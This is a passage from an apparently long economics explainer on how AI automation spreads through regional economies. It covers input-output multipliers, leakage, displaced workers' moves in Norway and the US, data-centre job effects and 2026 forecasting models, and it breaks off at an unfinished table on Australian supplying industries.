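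If the pattern holds for newer AI, adoption spreads from a firm to its suppliers, while lower prices pass to its customers. For example, an accountancy firm that automates would make accounts cheaper for its clients and encourage its own suppliers to automate.

The best causal evidence is about similar firms, which need not trade with each other. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries and told a random half how many similar firms had invested in AI. Most firms had underestimated the number. When the share of similar domestic firms that a company expected to invest rose by one percentage point, its own expected investment rate rose by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

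If every firm responded to its domestic peers at that rate, an initial 1-point rise would grow to about 2.3 points (1 + 0.57 + 0.57² + …). The sum has the same form as the rounds of purchases in an input-output model, but the influence runs between similar firms instead of along supply links. The experiment measured plans, though, and firms may not carry them out.

### Shared occupations

Customers and suppliers can also adopt AI at the same time because they employ people in the same occupations. Exporters, accountants and hauliers all have staff who process invoices. When software that does this work becomes good enough, all three may buy it within a few months, as though one had passed it to the next. A simple measure of an industry's exposure is

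exposureⱼ = Σₒ (occupation o's share of industry j's wages) × (share of o's tasks that AI can do)

If clerks earn 30 percent of wages at an exporter and 20 percent at its haulier, and AI can do half of a clerk's tasks, then 15 percent of the exporter's wages and 10 percent of the haulier's are exposed to AI. Neither figure depends on whether the firms trade with each other. A forecaster who believes this exposure determines adoption would use a table of occupations by industry to set new labour coefficients for every industry at once, before running the input-output model.

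The two explanations make different predictions:

| Comparison | If suppliers copy customers | If shared occupations explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar suppliers, only one of which has a customer that uses AI | That supplier adopts sooner | Both adopt at about the same time |
| Two firms with the same mix of jobs but no trading link | No reason to adopt together | Both adopt at about the same time |
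| A supplier with few exposed jobs whose customer adopts AI | More likely to adopt | No more likely to adopt |
| A programme gives free AI to randomly chosen customers | Their suppliers adopt more | Their suppliers don't change |

An input-output table can't support these comparisons, because it shows how much exporters buy from hauliers but not which exporter uses which haulier. Researchers would need records of sales between individual firms, each firm's jobs by occupation, and the date it began using AI for each kind of work. Even then, an imperfect measure of exposure could make customers seem more influential than they are. The randomised programme avoids this problem, and the European experiment shows that researchers can run a similar one with thousands of firms.

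Cen and colleagues' comparison with unconnected suppliers rules out a trend that affects all firms equally. But customers and suppliers might also adopt AI at similar times because they employ people in the same occupations. The comparison rules this out only if the unconnected firms employed a similar mix of workers to the real suppliers. Cen and colleagues suggest that governments subsidise AI at customer firms and let it spread from there. If shared occupations explain the timing, the subsidy would help only the firms that received it, and their suppliers would adopt AI when it suited their own work.

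## Local spending, worker moves and payments that leave the region

When service firms in the hypothetical region replaced half their staff with AI, they stopped paying $100m a year in local wages and began paying $25m a year to an AI provider elsewhere. Cheaper services then brought back about 240 jobs, but that figure does not account for the 2,000 laid-off workers' lost spending in local shops or where they look for work next. An input-output model can estimate the lost spending if the analyst knows how much of it stayed in the region, but it has no equation for the workers' next jobs.

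### Cutting a national table down to a region

Surveying every firm in a county about its suppliers is expensive, so analysts usually start from the national table and estimate how much of each purchase is local. Bess and Ambargis set out BEA's method, which for most industries relies on a location quotient:

LQᵢ = (industry i's share of the region's earnings) / (industry i's share of national earnings)

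If the quotient is 1 or more, BEA uses the national input coefficient unchanged. If it is below 1, BEA multiplies the national coefficient by the quotient. The idea is that a region with relatively few accountants can't meet all the local demand for accounting.

Suppose every job in the invented region pays $50,000. Service workers then earn $200m of the region's $615m, or 32.5 percent. If services account for 40.6 percent of earnings nationally, their location quotient is 0.8. Multiplying a national coefficient of 0.25 for exporters' purchases of services by 0.8 gives 0.20, the figure in the region's table. The other 0.05 is leakage, spending that leaves the region and so supports no further local jobs.

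The more exporters buy from outside, the smaller their multiplier. The table shows the effect of a $100m fall in exports, before any automation.

| Share of exporters' service purchases made locally | Local coefficient | Jobs lost in the region | Employment multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 525 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 480 | 2.40 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 390 | 1.95 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 300 | 1.50 |

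Location quotients can overstate local purchases when a region both imports and exports the same product, which economists call cross-hauling. Bess and Ambargis give the example of a warehouse that hires cleaners from outside its area, even though the area is full of cleaning firms. The quotient for cleaning is above 1, so the method credits the warehouse's whole cleaning bill to local firms, and the multiplier comes out too high. *Appropriate assumption on cross-hauling national input–output table regionalization* (Fujimoto, 2019) compares methods that allow for cross-hauling, but they need their own assumptions, such as that cross-hauling depends on the size of the region. When the shock starts at one large employer, the analyst can avoid the problem by asking the employer for a list of its suppliers.

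Cross-hauling is probably worse for office work than for oil-field work. A pump-repair crew has to drive to the well, but an exporter can use an accountant in another state while local accountants work for clients elsewhere. Owusu-Obeng and colleagues make a similar distinction for solar farms, assuming that administration and monitoring happen outside the host county while most routine site work stays inside it. In Ohio, smaller counties also gain 31 percent less per megawatt than large ones, which collect more property tax and have more of the suppliers that a project needs.

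A larger share of spending on AI leaves the region than of spending on local purchases or wages. Exporters in the hypothetical region pass on 40 cents of each dollar of revenue to local firms and workers, 30 cents as purchases and 10 cents as wages. The AI provider passes on nothing unless it has an office or a data centre there.

### The wages that shops lose

If the laid-off workers used to spend 40 percent of their $100m on local trade and transport, that industry loses $40m of sales. At 10 jobs per $1m, it loses 400 jobs in the first round, more than the 240 that the whole region regained through cheaper exports. Trade and transport had gained 72 jobs from those exports, so its net loss is 328.

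Shop workers also spend their pay in shops, so job losses there lead to further rounds of losses. Each $1m of lost sales removes 10 jobs and $500,000 of pay, of which $200,000 would have been spent in the same industry. Each round is therefore a fifth the size of the one before, and the loss grows from 400 jobs to 500. The 240 returning jobs support another 60 in the same way. Altogether the region loses 2,200 jobs, of which 1,952 are in services, so the employment multiplier rises from 0.9 to 1.1.

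But 40 percent is a high share. Some pay goes to taxes, savings, rent and online shopping, and commuters spend some of it where they live. BEA adjusts its regional multipliers for commuting, taxes and savings (Rzeznik 2018, *Regionalization in the RIMS II Model*). The national accounts also count only a shop's margin as its output, so a shop that buys goods for $70 and sells them for $100 has an output of $30. At a share of 24 percent, the first round eliminates 240 jobs, the same number that exports brought back, and at 15 percent it eliminates 150. The weak local spending effect found in Canada is another reason not to assume a large number.

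The result also depends on who gets the $75m a year that the service firms save after paying for AI. If the firms keep it as profit, no export jobs return, but local owners may spend some of it nearby. If the firms pass it on through lower prices, $30m goes to exporters, who pass it on to buyers outside the region, and $45m goes to the final buyers of services, who may be local residents.

| Who gets the $75m | Trade and transport jobs lost in the first round | Jobs regained through cheaper exports |
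|---|---|---|
| Owners who live elsewhere | 400 | 0 |
| Local owners who spend 20% of it on local trade and transport | 250 | 0 |
| Local owners who spend 40% of it there | 100 | 0 |
| Customers, if all the final buyers live elsewhere | 400 | 240 |
| Customers, if all the final buyers live locally and spend 40% of their saving on local trade and transport | 220 | 240 |

A town of owner-managed accountancy practices would lose much less spending than a town where national chains run the same offices. An input-output table doesn't distinguish the two towns, because it puts all profits in one row wherever the owners live.

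If unemployment benefits replaced half of the lost pay, the first-round loss would be 200 jobs instead of 400 until the benefits ran out. New jobs would help for longer. If 1,000 of the 2,000 workers found local jobs at $40,000, the region would recover $40m of payroll and the first-round loss would fall to 240 jobs. The region gains this full amount only if those jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. If a displaced bookkeeper takes a job that another resident would have filled, total local pay doesn't rise.

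Migration increases the spending loss, because people who leave take their benefits and savings with them. If 500 of the 2,000 workers left and the rest drew benefits at half pay, the first round would eliminate 250 jobs instead of 200. But those who stayed would face less competition for work.

### Where displaced oil workers went

The best evidence on how job-seekers affect other industries comes from Norway after the oil price collapse of 2014. Lorentzen (2026), in *Domino Effects*, follows workers through the country's employment registers. Of the people who worked in oil in 2013, 14.9 percent had a job in another sector by 2017. Relative to the size of the receiving sector, these workers moved most into electricity and gas supply, construction, professional and technical services, and administrative support. Only 9.3 percent of those who changed sector had also changed commuting zone.

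Lorentzen wanted to know what happened to the people already working in those sectors. Comparing sectors by how many oil workers they actually received would be misleading, since job-seekers head for sectors that are doing well. The study instead predicts the inflow from data that predate the crash:

exposure = (oil's share of workers in the zone) × (share of the sector's workers nationwide who once worked in oil)

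The comparison removes the effects of anything that hit a whole zone or sector in a given year, including the general fall in local spending. The sample consists of people who stayed in the same zone and the same non-tradable sector, meaning one that gets less than a quarter of its value added from exports. By 2017, workers at the 90th percentile of exposure earned 1.93 percent less, relative to 2013, than workers with no exposure, and workers with average exposure earned 0.33 percent less. More exposed workers were also more likely to leave their sector or zone. The results barely change when Lorentzen accounts for each sector's sales to the oil industry, so supplier links to that industry don't explain the loss.

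To estimate the total effect, Lorentzen builds a model in which people choose a sector according to their skills, the pay, their tastes and the cost of switching. He then uses it to simulate a 50 percent fall in the oil price in each of Norway's 46 commuting zones. The figures below give the fall in non-tradable wages as a share of the fall in oil wages in the same zone.

| Who can change sector | Average | Largest in any sector and zone |
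|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.2% | 32.0% |
| Oil workers only | 11.4% | 49.2% |
| Nobody, so only lower local spending matters | 7.2% | 35.2% |
| Everyone, at no cost | 5.3% | 57.1% |

The headline figure of 32 percent is about five times the average and comes from a place with an unusually large oil industry.

When oil workers crowd into a sector, some of the people already there move to other sectors, which spreads the loss. In the median zone, net moves between sectors other than oil were 63 percent as large as the net outflow from oil. If only the oil workers can move, the average wage loss nearly doubles. The average loss is smaller when everyone can move than when nobody can, partly because some people move to industries that sell at world prices, where an extra worker doesn't push down the wage.

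A model of only the lost local spending would have predicted a wage loss of 7.2 percent, close to the actual average of 6.2 percent. But such a model gives every non-tradable sector in a zone the same wage loss, so it can't identify the sectors that displaced workers crowd into. A standard input-output model holds wages fixed, so it would predict no wage loss.

These percentages come from a simplified simulation in which nobody becomes unemployed or moves to another zone. Labour is the only input to production, so oil wages fall as far as the oil price does. Lorentzen also estimates workers' skills and switching costs from a single zone, Stavanger, the centre of the Norwegian oil industry.

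American oil and coal workers moved much more than the Norwegian workers did. *Trapped or Transferred* (Hyun 2025) uses US Census Bureau records of 1.35 million workers who left jobs in fossil-fuel extraction between 1999 and 2019. One year after leaving those jobs, 20.7 percent had left their commuting zone, and by the seventh year 38.2 percent had. The Norwegian percentage covers only people who had switched to another sector, so the two aren't directly comparable, but migration clearly matters more to a forecast for Wyoming than to one for Stavanger.

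Hyun measures each zone's exposure by multiplying the change in fossil-fuel employment in the rest of the country by the depth of the zone's deposits. Sites with deeper deposits tend to close first when prices fall because extraction costs more. Earnings fell for about seven years after a shock and had only partly recovered after ten. Workers who stayed in fossil fuels lost nearly twice as much as those who switched to another sector.

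That doesn't prove that switching would have helped the people who stayed. About 75 percent of drilling jobs are in occupations that rarely exist outside the fossil fuel industry, so many drillers had few jobs to switch to. People who moved away did worse than those who remained, but they were also younger and had already been earning less.

The number of local employers also mattered. Among workers who stayed in both the zone and the industry, those in places with many competing fossil-fuel employers nearly recovered their old earnings in the long run, while those in places with few did not. An area's input-output table would be the same whether one company or twenty bought all the drilling services.

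### Fewer exits from office work

Office workers have an advantage over drillers in finding new work because, as Hyun notes, clerks and managers have skills that transfer easily between industries. A bookkeeper who loses a job at an accountancy firm, for example, can apply to a hospital or a haulier. That helps when one employer closes, but much less if the hospital and the haulier are also buying software that automates bookkeeping.

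Office jobs can become harder for displaced service workers to find even without layoffs in other sectors. The invented region has about 10,300 jobs left after services are automated. If a fifth of them fall vacant each year and 30 percent of those vacancies are office jobs, there are about 620 office vacancies a year. If AI lets employers leave half of these unfilled, 2,000 displaced service workers are competing for about 310 jobs.

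Oil workers have also moved into these fields. Two of the four sectors that took in the most Norwegian oil workers relative to their size, professional services and administrative support, consist largely of office work. In the United States, according to *From "Dirty-to-Green" to "Fossil-Fuel-to-All"*, routine manual workers make up less than half of the fossil-fuel workforce at risk, and the rest have technical, administrative or professional jobs. If AI has reduced hiring in those fields by the next oil bust, oil workers may fare worse than they did in the last one.

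In Lorentzen's simulation, the average wage loss nearly doubled when people in the receiving sectors couldn't move on, which gives a rough idea of how much blocked moves matter. AI is unlikely to block moves so completely, because firms adopt it at different times and construction, care and other hands-on work remain open to people who can retrain. Those sectors would then take in more job-seekers than they did after 2014, which would put more pressure on their wages.

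How many exits close depends on a region's mix of work. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, combine two scores for each occupation: the share of its tasks that a leading AI model could do or speed up, and the share for which people already use Anthropic's Claude at work. The study is about energy, but its totals imply these averages, weighted by employment:

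| Type of workplace | Tasks AI could do or speed up | Tasks with observed use |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 62% | 17% |
| Industry | 24% | 1% |
| Commercial and industrial transport | 33% | under 1% |

A hypothetical city with 80 percent of its jobs in commercial buildings, 15 percent in industry and 5 percent in transport is about 14 percent exposed by observed use. A factory town with a split of 50, 35 and 15 is about 9 percent exposed, which makes the city roughly one and a half times as exposed as the town. By potential use, the figures are 55 and 44 percent, a ratio of only 1.25, so the factory town may simply be affected later.

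The regions most exposed to AI differ from those most exposed to oil. He and colleagues describe Texas, Louisiana and Indiana as heavy in industry and freight, and New York and Massachusetts as dominated by commercial work. A multiplier estimated in an oil region therefore comes from the kind of place where AI has so far been used less. However, exposure includes tasks that AI only speeds up, so it isn't the same as job loss, and use of Claude is an imperfect guide to the use of AI in general.

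### Data centres as a local boom

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* that cloud computing depends on buildings that occupy land and draw power continuously. Of all AI's effects on a region, the construction of these data centers most resembles an oil boom. A company from elsewhere spends a large sum at one site, which raises final demand, so the quantity model applies in its ordinary form.

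The input-output model performs reasonably well on construction. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* uses data for 2000–2024 to compare Texas counties before and after data centres opened with counties that had none. Each opening added about 195 jobs in non-residential building. An input-output study of a data centre in Nebraska had estimated 154 construction jobs. The two studies cover different states and projects, so the closeness is partly luck, but the model gave the right order of magnitude.

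Specialised contractors from outside the community often fill those construction jobs, and much of their pay leaves with them, according to Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers*. The jobs are also temporary. Alvarez and colleagues find the largest effects on construction employment soon after data centres expand. Bess and Ambargis warn that when a boost to demand is short, local firms may raise output without hiring as many people as a multiplier predicts.

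The Nebraska study put permanent jobs at 37. Hicks's estimate for the narrow industry that includes data centres is similar, at 46, but is not statistically distinguishable from zero. He finds no net gain for the information sector as a whole. New data-centre jobs appeared while other information employers in the same counties cut staff, and some workers may have kept the same job while their employer's industry code changed. The input-output figure is a gross number because the model assumes every new job goes to someone who would otherwise have had no job.

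Wu and Liu, in *Where the CHIPS Fall*, find a similar offset in Maricopa County, Arizona, where companies have committed about $300 billion to semiconductor plants and are building them. Total employment rose a lot, but the number of semiconductor manufacturing jobs showed no measurable net change, because hiring at new plants made up for cuts at old ones.

National estimates of the permanent effect differ widely:

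- Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places that got a large data centre with places where the developer announced one and then cancelled it. The results imply roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, with no change in wages.
- An earlier version, Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, used about half as many facilities and a different method, and found a 4 to 5 percent rise in total private employment.
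- Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel*, compare counties before and after their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Employment eventually rose by about 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and hardly at all in less populous ones.

In a county with 100,000 jobs, 4 percent is 4,000 jobs, at least 20 times the revised Brookings figure. It is hard to believe that one building with a few hundred staff at most could add that many. Some of the counties in Yue and Zeng's data went on to attract more data centres, which would account for part of the gap. Developers also choose places that are already growing. Bahar and Wright found that counties with data centres had been growing faster before the facilities arrived, and Alvarez and colleagues criticise studies that compare counties before and after entry on the same grounds.

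Alvarez and colleagues try to avoid the problem by predicting where data centres would grow from old features of each county, such as its distance from long-haul fibre lines, and from the industry's growth abroad. They find lasting gains in total employment. According to Altiorem's *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*, the estimate in the first version of the paper shrank by a third and lost statistical significance when they compared counties only within the same state. They have since rebuilt the method, and the gains remain. One more data centre probably adds permanent jobs in the low hundreds, but the evidence doesn't yet rule out considerably more in a large city.

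The contrast between cities and rural areas is easier to trust, because leakage would produce it. Yue and Zeng attribute it to the contractors, equipment suppliers, professional firms and skilled workers that cities already have. A rural county has to bring in most of them, so most of the money leaves.

Data centres can also raise costs for others nearby. Yue and Zeng estimate that retail electricity prices rise by about 5 percent after one opens, although they are less sure of this than of their other results. Other local employers then face the kind of cost shock the price model describes, while construction booms.

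Tax revenue may be worth more to a host county than the jobs. Kern County's schools draw on property taxes from oil, and one large data-centre campus can become one of a county's biggest taxpayers. The public's share of that money depends on the terms of the deal. Virginia gave up an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year through its sales-tax exemption for data centres, according to Brookings.

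Data centres may also be built outside the places that lose office work. If the invented region attracted one with 150 permanent jobs, those jobs would replace about 7 percent of the 2,200 lost to service automation. If the data centre went to another state, the region's $25m a year would help to pay for it.

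## Forecasts of automation made with input-output models

Forecasting automation with an input-output model requires new coefficients. In the 1980s, Leontief entered them by hand for future years. Several models published in 2026 instead let firms respond to prices, so some coefficients change within the calculation.

### Coefficients chosen by scenario

Leontief and the economist Faye Duchin forecast how computer-based automation would affect US employment up to 2000. They published the forecast as a report, *The impacts of automation on employment, 1963-2000* (1984), and then as a book in 1986. They concentrated on manufacturing, office work, education and health care.

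In simplified form, their model solves two equations for each year t:

xₜ = Aₜxₜ + kₜ + fₜ

Lₜ = ℓₜxₜ

Here kₜ is investment and fₜ is the rest of final demand. The input coefficients A and the labour coefficients ℓ now vary over time, because the forecaster changes them to match a scenario, a set of assumptions about how fast firms adopt the new equipment. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, explain that final demand other than investment came from outside the model, and that the labour coefficients covered 53 occupations.

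An input-output model without investment would leave out the jobs supported by spending on new equipment, and the later decline in those jobs. Suppose an industry has an output of $1,000m and employs 3 clerks per $1m, and a scenario halves that coefficient. The industry then needs 1,500 fewer clerks. While it installs the computers that replace them, it spends $60m a year on equipment. If computer makers and their suppliers employ 8 people per $1m, that spending supports 480 jobs, so the net loss is 1,020. Once every office has its computers, the industry buys only $20m of replacements a year. That supports 160 jobs, and the net loss grows to 1,340.

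Leontief and Duchin accounted for the extra workers needed to make computer equipment and concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy managed the transition. US unemployment in 2000 was about 4 percent, so their broad conclusion held up.

An accurate forecast of total employment is a weak test of the method, though, because output is tied to a final demand that the forecaster chooses, and the total number of jobs depends heavily on that choice. A forecaster who was far too optimistic about office computers could still get total employment right by also assuming strong growth in final demand.

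Errors in labour coefficients are easier to see in forecasts for single occupations, because overall economic growth does less to hide them. In the 1980s, some forecasters expected office technology to reduce clerical employment. But the equipment of the time raised productivity only modestly, and clerical jobs were concentrated in industries that were growing faster than average. A scenario that cut the clerical coefficient too far would have been wrong about clerical employment even if its table of purchases was accurate.

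### Where the new coefficients came from

For industrial robots, Ayres and colleagues suggest starting from engineering estimates of how many workers in an occupation the technology could affect, and how many of those employers would actually displace. In its simplest form,

new labour coefficient = old coefficient × (1 − share of workers affected × share of those displaced).

In an earlier survey, Ayres and a colleague asked US firms what share of machine operatives robots could replace. The firms' answer was 13.6 percent for simple robots and 39.5 percent for a more intelligent type. If employers displaced half of those workers, the labour coefficient would fall by 7 percent with simple robots and 20 percent with the more intelligent type. Before any input-output calculation, that is 68,000 or almost 200,000 jobs lost per million operatives.

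McCurdy addressed this uncertainty in *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change* by simulating alternative scenarios for Canada to find probable upper and lower bounds. He also separated the occupational changes that came from higher labour productivity and different material inputs from those that came from changes in final demand. This is useful for a regional forecast because local officials may know a good deal about a large employer's staffing plans but very little about its future sales.

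Ayres and colleagues regarded input-output analysis as a powerful way to estimate employment effects but listed several weaknesses. Leontief and Duchin relied on tables for 1967, 1972 and 1977, so the newest was 23 years old by the end of the forecast. Each column of a table also describes the average technology of an industry, and a few highly automated factories barely change the average. A change that transforms a plant could therefore be smaller than the margin of error in a national model, even though it would be easy to see in a town where that plant is the main employer.

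Their most important criticism is that lower costs do not raise demand through lower prices in either the Leontief and Duchin model or an Austrian model from 1981. A model without this effect would omit all 240 jobs that came back in the invented region when exports became cheaper.

### Coefficients that respond to prices

Two types of model include this response. A general equilibrium model adds supply and demand equations for every product, for labour and for capital, and finds prices at which all the markets balance. An agent-based model follows buyers and sellers step by step and allows shortages and unsold stock. Both usually start from an input-output table, and both give results for each industry, unlike the second-order formulas for GDP.

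Dueñas and Mandel use an agent-based model of 163 industries in 49 countries or regions. Each country or region has one firm representing each industry, three groups of workers divided by skill, and one group of capital owners.

Each simulated year has 20 steps. At each step, buyers divide their money among suppliers, and prices move halfway towards the level that would balance supply and demand. Firms then shift their spending shares halfway towards the cheapest combination at the new prices. If a supplier has too little stock, all its customers receive less than they ordered.

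The shock raises productivity in six digital industries by 35 percent over ten years. These include computer services and computer manufacturing, but also electrical machinery, precision instruments, and post and telecommunications. The simulation runs for five years after productivity stops rising.

Dueñas and Mandel run the shock through two versions of the economy:

- With low embeddedness, all firms treat digital products like other purchased inputs. The elasticity of substitution between digital products and the firm's own labour and capital is 0.33.
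- With high embeddedness, 49 industries that are more exposed to digital technology can replace labour and capital with digital products directly, at an elasticity of 0.80.

A 35 percent productivity gain would, on its own, lower the price of digital products by 26 percent. Firms would then use about 10 percent more of them relative to labour in the first version and 27 percent more in the second. Both elasticities lie between 0 (Leontief, with fixed quantities) and 1 (Cobb-Douglas, with fixed expenditure shares), so firms buy more digital products but spend less on them relative to wages.

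| Result at the end of the simulation | Low embeddedness | High embeddedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gross output, European Union | about +4% | about +5% |
| GDP, European Union | about +3% | about +3%, slightly higher |
| Gross output, China and Korea | smaller rise | about +11% |
| GDP, China | smaller rise | nearly +6% |

Gross output rises more than GDP because it includes sales between firms. The gap is widest in the digital industries. With high embeddedness, their output roughly doubles in China and Korea, but their value added rises less. The largest increase in value added among the countries shown is just over 70 percent, in China. Gains are much smaller in other sectors, and value added in agriculture and food falls in Mexico, India and Canada.

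The choice of elasticity affects forecasts of output more than forecasts of GDP. With a productivity gain of 40 percent, raising the higher elasticity from 0.50 to 1.25 increases the gain in world output from 6.1 to 9.1 percent, but increases the gain in world GDP only from 4.1 to 4.5 percent. Regional job forecasts made by multiplying output by jobs per unit of output therefore depend heavily on the elasticity, even though it hardly affects the forecast of national GDP.

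### A larger role for digital suppliers

Industries also change position in the supply chain during the simulation. Dueñas and Mandel measure upstreamness, the average number of stages between an industry's output and final demand. An industry that sells only to final buyers scores 1. Before automation, services in the invented region scored 1.4 because 40 percent of their sales passed through one further industry, the exporters. Downstreamness is the corresponding distance from the start of the chain, labour and capital.

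As digital industries become more productive, they buy fewer inputs per unit of output, and other industries use more of their products. This moves digital industries further from final demand and closer to labour and capital. Services and manufacturing mostly move further from both ends of the supply chain, because they buy more inputs per unit of output and belong to longer chains.

These changes affect only links that existed at the start. Like RAS, the simulation can't turn a zero in the table into a positive number.

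### Fixed national employment

The model also fixes the total hours worked in each country by each skill group, so it can't produce a net loss of jobs. If an industry needs less labour, its wages fall and some of its workers gradually move to industries that pay more. Dueñas and Mandel measure the remaining pressure to move with a labour gap:

gap = hours worked in the industry × (1 − industry's wage / average wage)

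An industry with 1,000 hours of work and a wage 5 percent below average has a gap of 50 hours, the number of hours that would have to leave the industry to match an allocation with equal pay across industries. The gap indicates where people could lose work if their industry contracted and they could not find work in another, but nobody in the simulation is unemployed.

With high embeddedness, hours in digital industries rise by about 8 to 10 percent for some skill groups in Japan, Brazil, Italy and France, while services lose less than 1 percent of their hours. Applying the old labour coefficients to the new output would therefore greatly overestimate the number of digital jobs. Outside the digital industries, total pay falls in most sectors, often by a larger percentage than hours. Because the model holds employment fixed, what might have been job losses appear as lower pay.

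If workers can't change industry at all, the unmet demand for labour in digital industries is often 8 to 10 percent of those industries' initial hours. In Germany, the hours that would have to move are 1.0 to 1.3 percent of the national total, depending on skill. That share falls by about half if workers can change industry quickly.

To determine which workers can move between industries, the model treats industries that buy similar inputs as having similar skills. This rule is questionable because two offices may buy the same software and electricity while one employs nurses and the other clerks. Evidence from Norway and the United States suggests that workers' occupations and past moves are better guides to who can move.

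### Letting employers choose between workers and AI

Unlike Dueñas and Mandel, Lennox and Dixon (2026) model the automation of individual tasks. Their paper, *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, uses a general equilibrium model of Australia with 45 industries and 97 occupations.

As in Restrepo's model, employers choose the cheapest way to do each task. Here the options are a worker alone, a worker who uses AI, or a machine that uses AI:

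cost of task = lowest of { w, (w + s)/g, (r + s)/a }

Here w is the cost of the worker, s the cost of AI services and r the cost of the equipment. In the full model, s can differ between a worker and a machine. The number g is how much more productive AI makes the worker, and a is the productivity of the machine compared with that of a worker alone. Suppose a worker costs $40, AI services $4 and equipment $20.

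| Task | g | a | Worker alone | Worker with AI | Machine with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 1.5 | 0.6 | $40 | **$29** | $40 |
| Sorting forms | 1.5 | 1.2 | $40 | $29 | **$20** |
| Calming an angry customer | 1.05 | 0.3 | **$40** | $42 | $80 |

The employer's choices change with prices. If the worker's cost rose to $60, drafting letters with AI help would cost $43, and the employer would give that task to the machine as well.

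Nobody has measured g and a for every task in an economy, so Lennox and Dixon assume that both vary between tasks according to a bell-like distribution with a long upper tail. Under this assumption, AI is enormously helpful in a few tasks and moderately helpful in many. They set the averages for each occupation using scores from an Australian government agency, which had language models assess descriptions of tasks.

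Weighted by employment, those scores imply that AI could help with 64 percent of tasks and could take over 38 percent, with many tasks in both groups. In the simulation, employers use AI to help workers in 46.7 percent of tasks and to replace them in only 9.1 percent. Many of the tasks that AI could take over are cheaper when a worker does them with AI.

GDP is 29.8 percent higher after roughly two decades. About a third of that gain comes directly from tasks being done better. The rest depends on a large rise in investment, which is possible because the model lets capital expand freely at a fixed rate of return. Australians must save more to fund this investment, so their consumption rises by only 16.2 percent. Labour's share of income falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent.

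### Why no jobs disappear in the Australian forecast

Like Dueñas and Mandel, Lennox and Dixon fix the size of the workforce. Their accounts of each occupation show how much that assumption affects the results. The figures are in thousands of workers, out of a workforce of 17.3 million.

| | Clerical and administrative | Technicians and trades | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less work done without AI | −1,357 | −1,329 | −12,112 |
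| More work done with AI | +718 | +813 | +7,345 |
| Substitution between labour and other capital | +10 | +3 | +82 |
| Growth and change in output | +441 | +638 | +4,684 |
| Net change (rounded) | −187 | +124 | 0 |

If output had stayed the same, employers would have needed about 4.7 million fewer workers, or 27 percent of the workforce. A quantity model would produce roughly the same loss with the new labour coefficients and unchanged final demand. In the general equilibrium model, growth adds back the same number of jobs because wages and output are assumed to adjust until everyone has a job. The zero in the last column follows from that assumption, so the model's forecast is the differences between occupations, which range from a fall of 22 percent to a rise of 13 percent.

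It would be hard for extra output to raise the demand for labour by 4.7 million, and harder still for it to produce a proportionate rise in a single town. The Australian result depends on national savings and on a 10 percent outward shift in demand for the country's exports, which represents growth from AI elsewhere. If a town loses office work and the new investment goes to mines on the other side of the country, its residents benefit only by moving or finding other work nearby.

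The GDP gain ranges from 18.3 to 45.9 percent across the sensitivity tests. The result depends most on the assumed number of tasks with very large productivity gains. The elasticities between tasks, and between tasks and capital, matter much less. Setting them at 0.75 instead of 0.25 moves the GDP gain by just 2.6 points. Nobody yet has good data on those very large productivity gains, so a more detailed input-output table would barely narrow the range.

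### When wages cannot fall

Full employment is a more reasonable assumption over twenty years than over two. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, examines the short run. Its model economy has two sectors, and only the one with 30 percent of spending and workers adopts AI. In the period when AI arrives, wages can't fall, prices adjust only partly, and workers can't change sectors.

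One study compares two shocks to a sector. Augmentation makes workers 3 percent more productive in the tasks they already do. Automation raises the share of tasks done by capital from 30 to 34 percent. Either would raise the sector's output by about 2 percent if everybody kept their job.

The difference between augmentation and automation is easiest to follow if prices are free to move. Households in the main version of the model spend a fixed share of their money on each sector, so the AI sector's revenue stays the same. After augmentation, its prices fall enough to sell the extra output, and it keeps all its workers. After automation, labour's share of its costs falls from 70 to 66 percent. With the same revenue and wage, the sector can employ only 66/70 of its workers, so 5.7 percent lose their jobs.

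When prices are slow to adjust, augmentation reduces employment too, because firms can't sell all the extra output at prices that are still too high. In Brault and colleagues' model, restoring full employment would take an interest rate cut of 1.48 percentage points for augmentation and 3.34 points for automation. Lower rates also raise spending in the other sector, which has no spare workers, so prices there rise.

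Brault and colleagues find that the interest rate cut required after automation would shrink from 3.34 to 1.05 points if workers could change sector at no cost. A county where displaced bookkeepers have few other employers is closer to the 3.34-point case, and it cannot cut interest rates itself.

In this model, automation raises the sector's costs, whereas AI lowered the cost of services in the invented region by 15 percent. Costs rise in the model because the sector has a fixed stock of capital, so the price of using machines goes up when every firm tries to replace workers with them at once. Brault and colleagues note that the increase would be smaller, and could disappear, if the supply of capital could grow. An accountancy firm that rents AI from a large provider has little effect on the provider's prices, so the assumption of a fixed stock describes its situation poorly. The assumption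 may be more accurate for a whole country during a shortage of chips.

### What the models predict for suppliers

None of these models divides a country into regions, and they disagree about which relationships automation can change.

| Model | What can change | What stays fixed | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief and Duchin | Input and labour coefficients, by scenario | Demand does not respond to lower costs | United States |
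| Dueñas and Mandel | Input coefficients and spending shares, in response to prices | The list of supplier links; each country's total employment | 49 countries or groups of countries |
| Lennox and Dixon | Labour coefficients and purchases of AI services | Quantities of all other purchased inputs per unit of output; total employment | Australia |
| Brault and colleagues | Labour's share of costs; total employment | Households' spending shares, in the main version | One economy without regions |

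In all the models that include suppliers, providers of the new technology gain. In Jackson and Kanik's theory, producers of automation and their own suppliers also become more important. The Australian model shows how uneven the gains could be. The last column below gives how much of each industry's growth comes from other industries using more of its product per unit of output.

| Supplying industry in Australia | Growth in value added | Part due to heavier use by other industries |
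|---|---|---|
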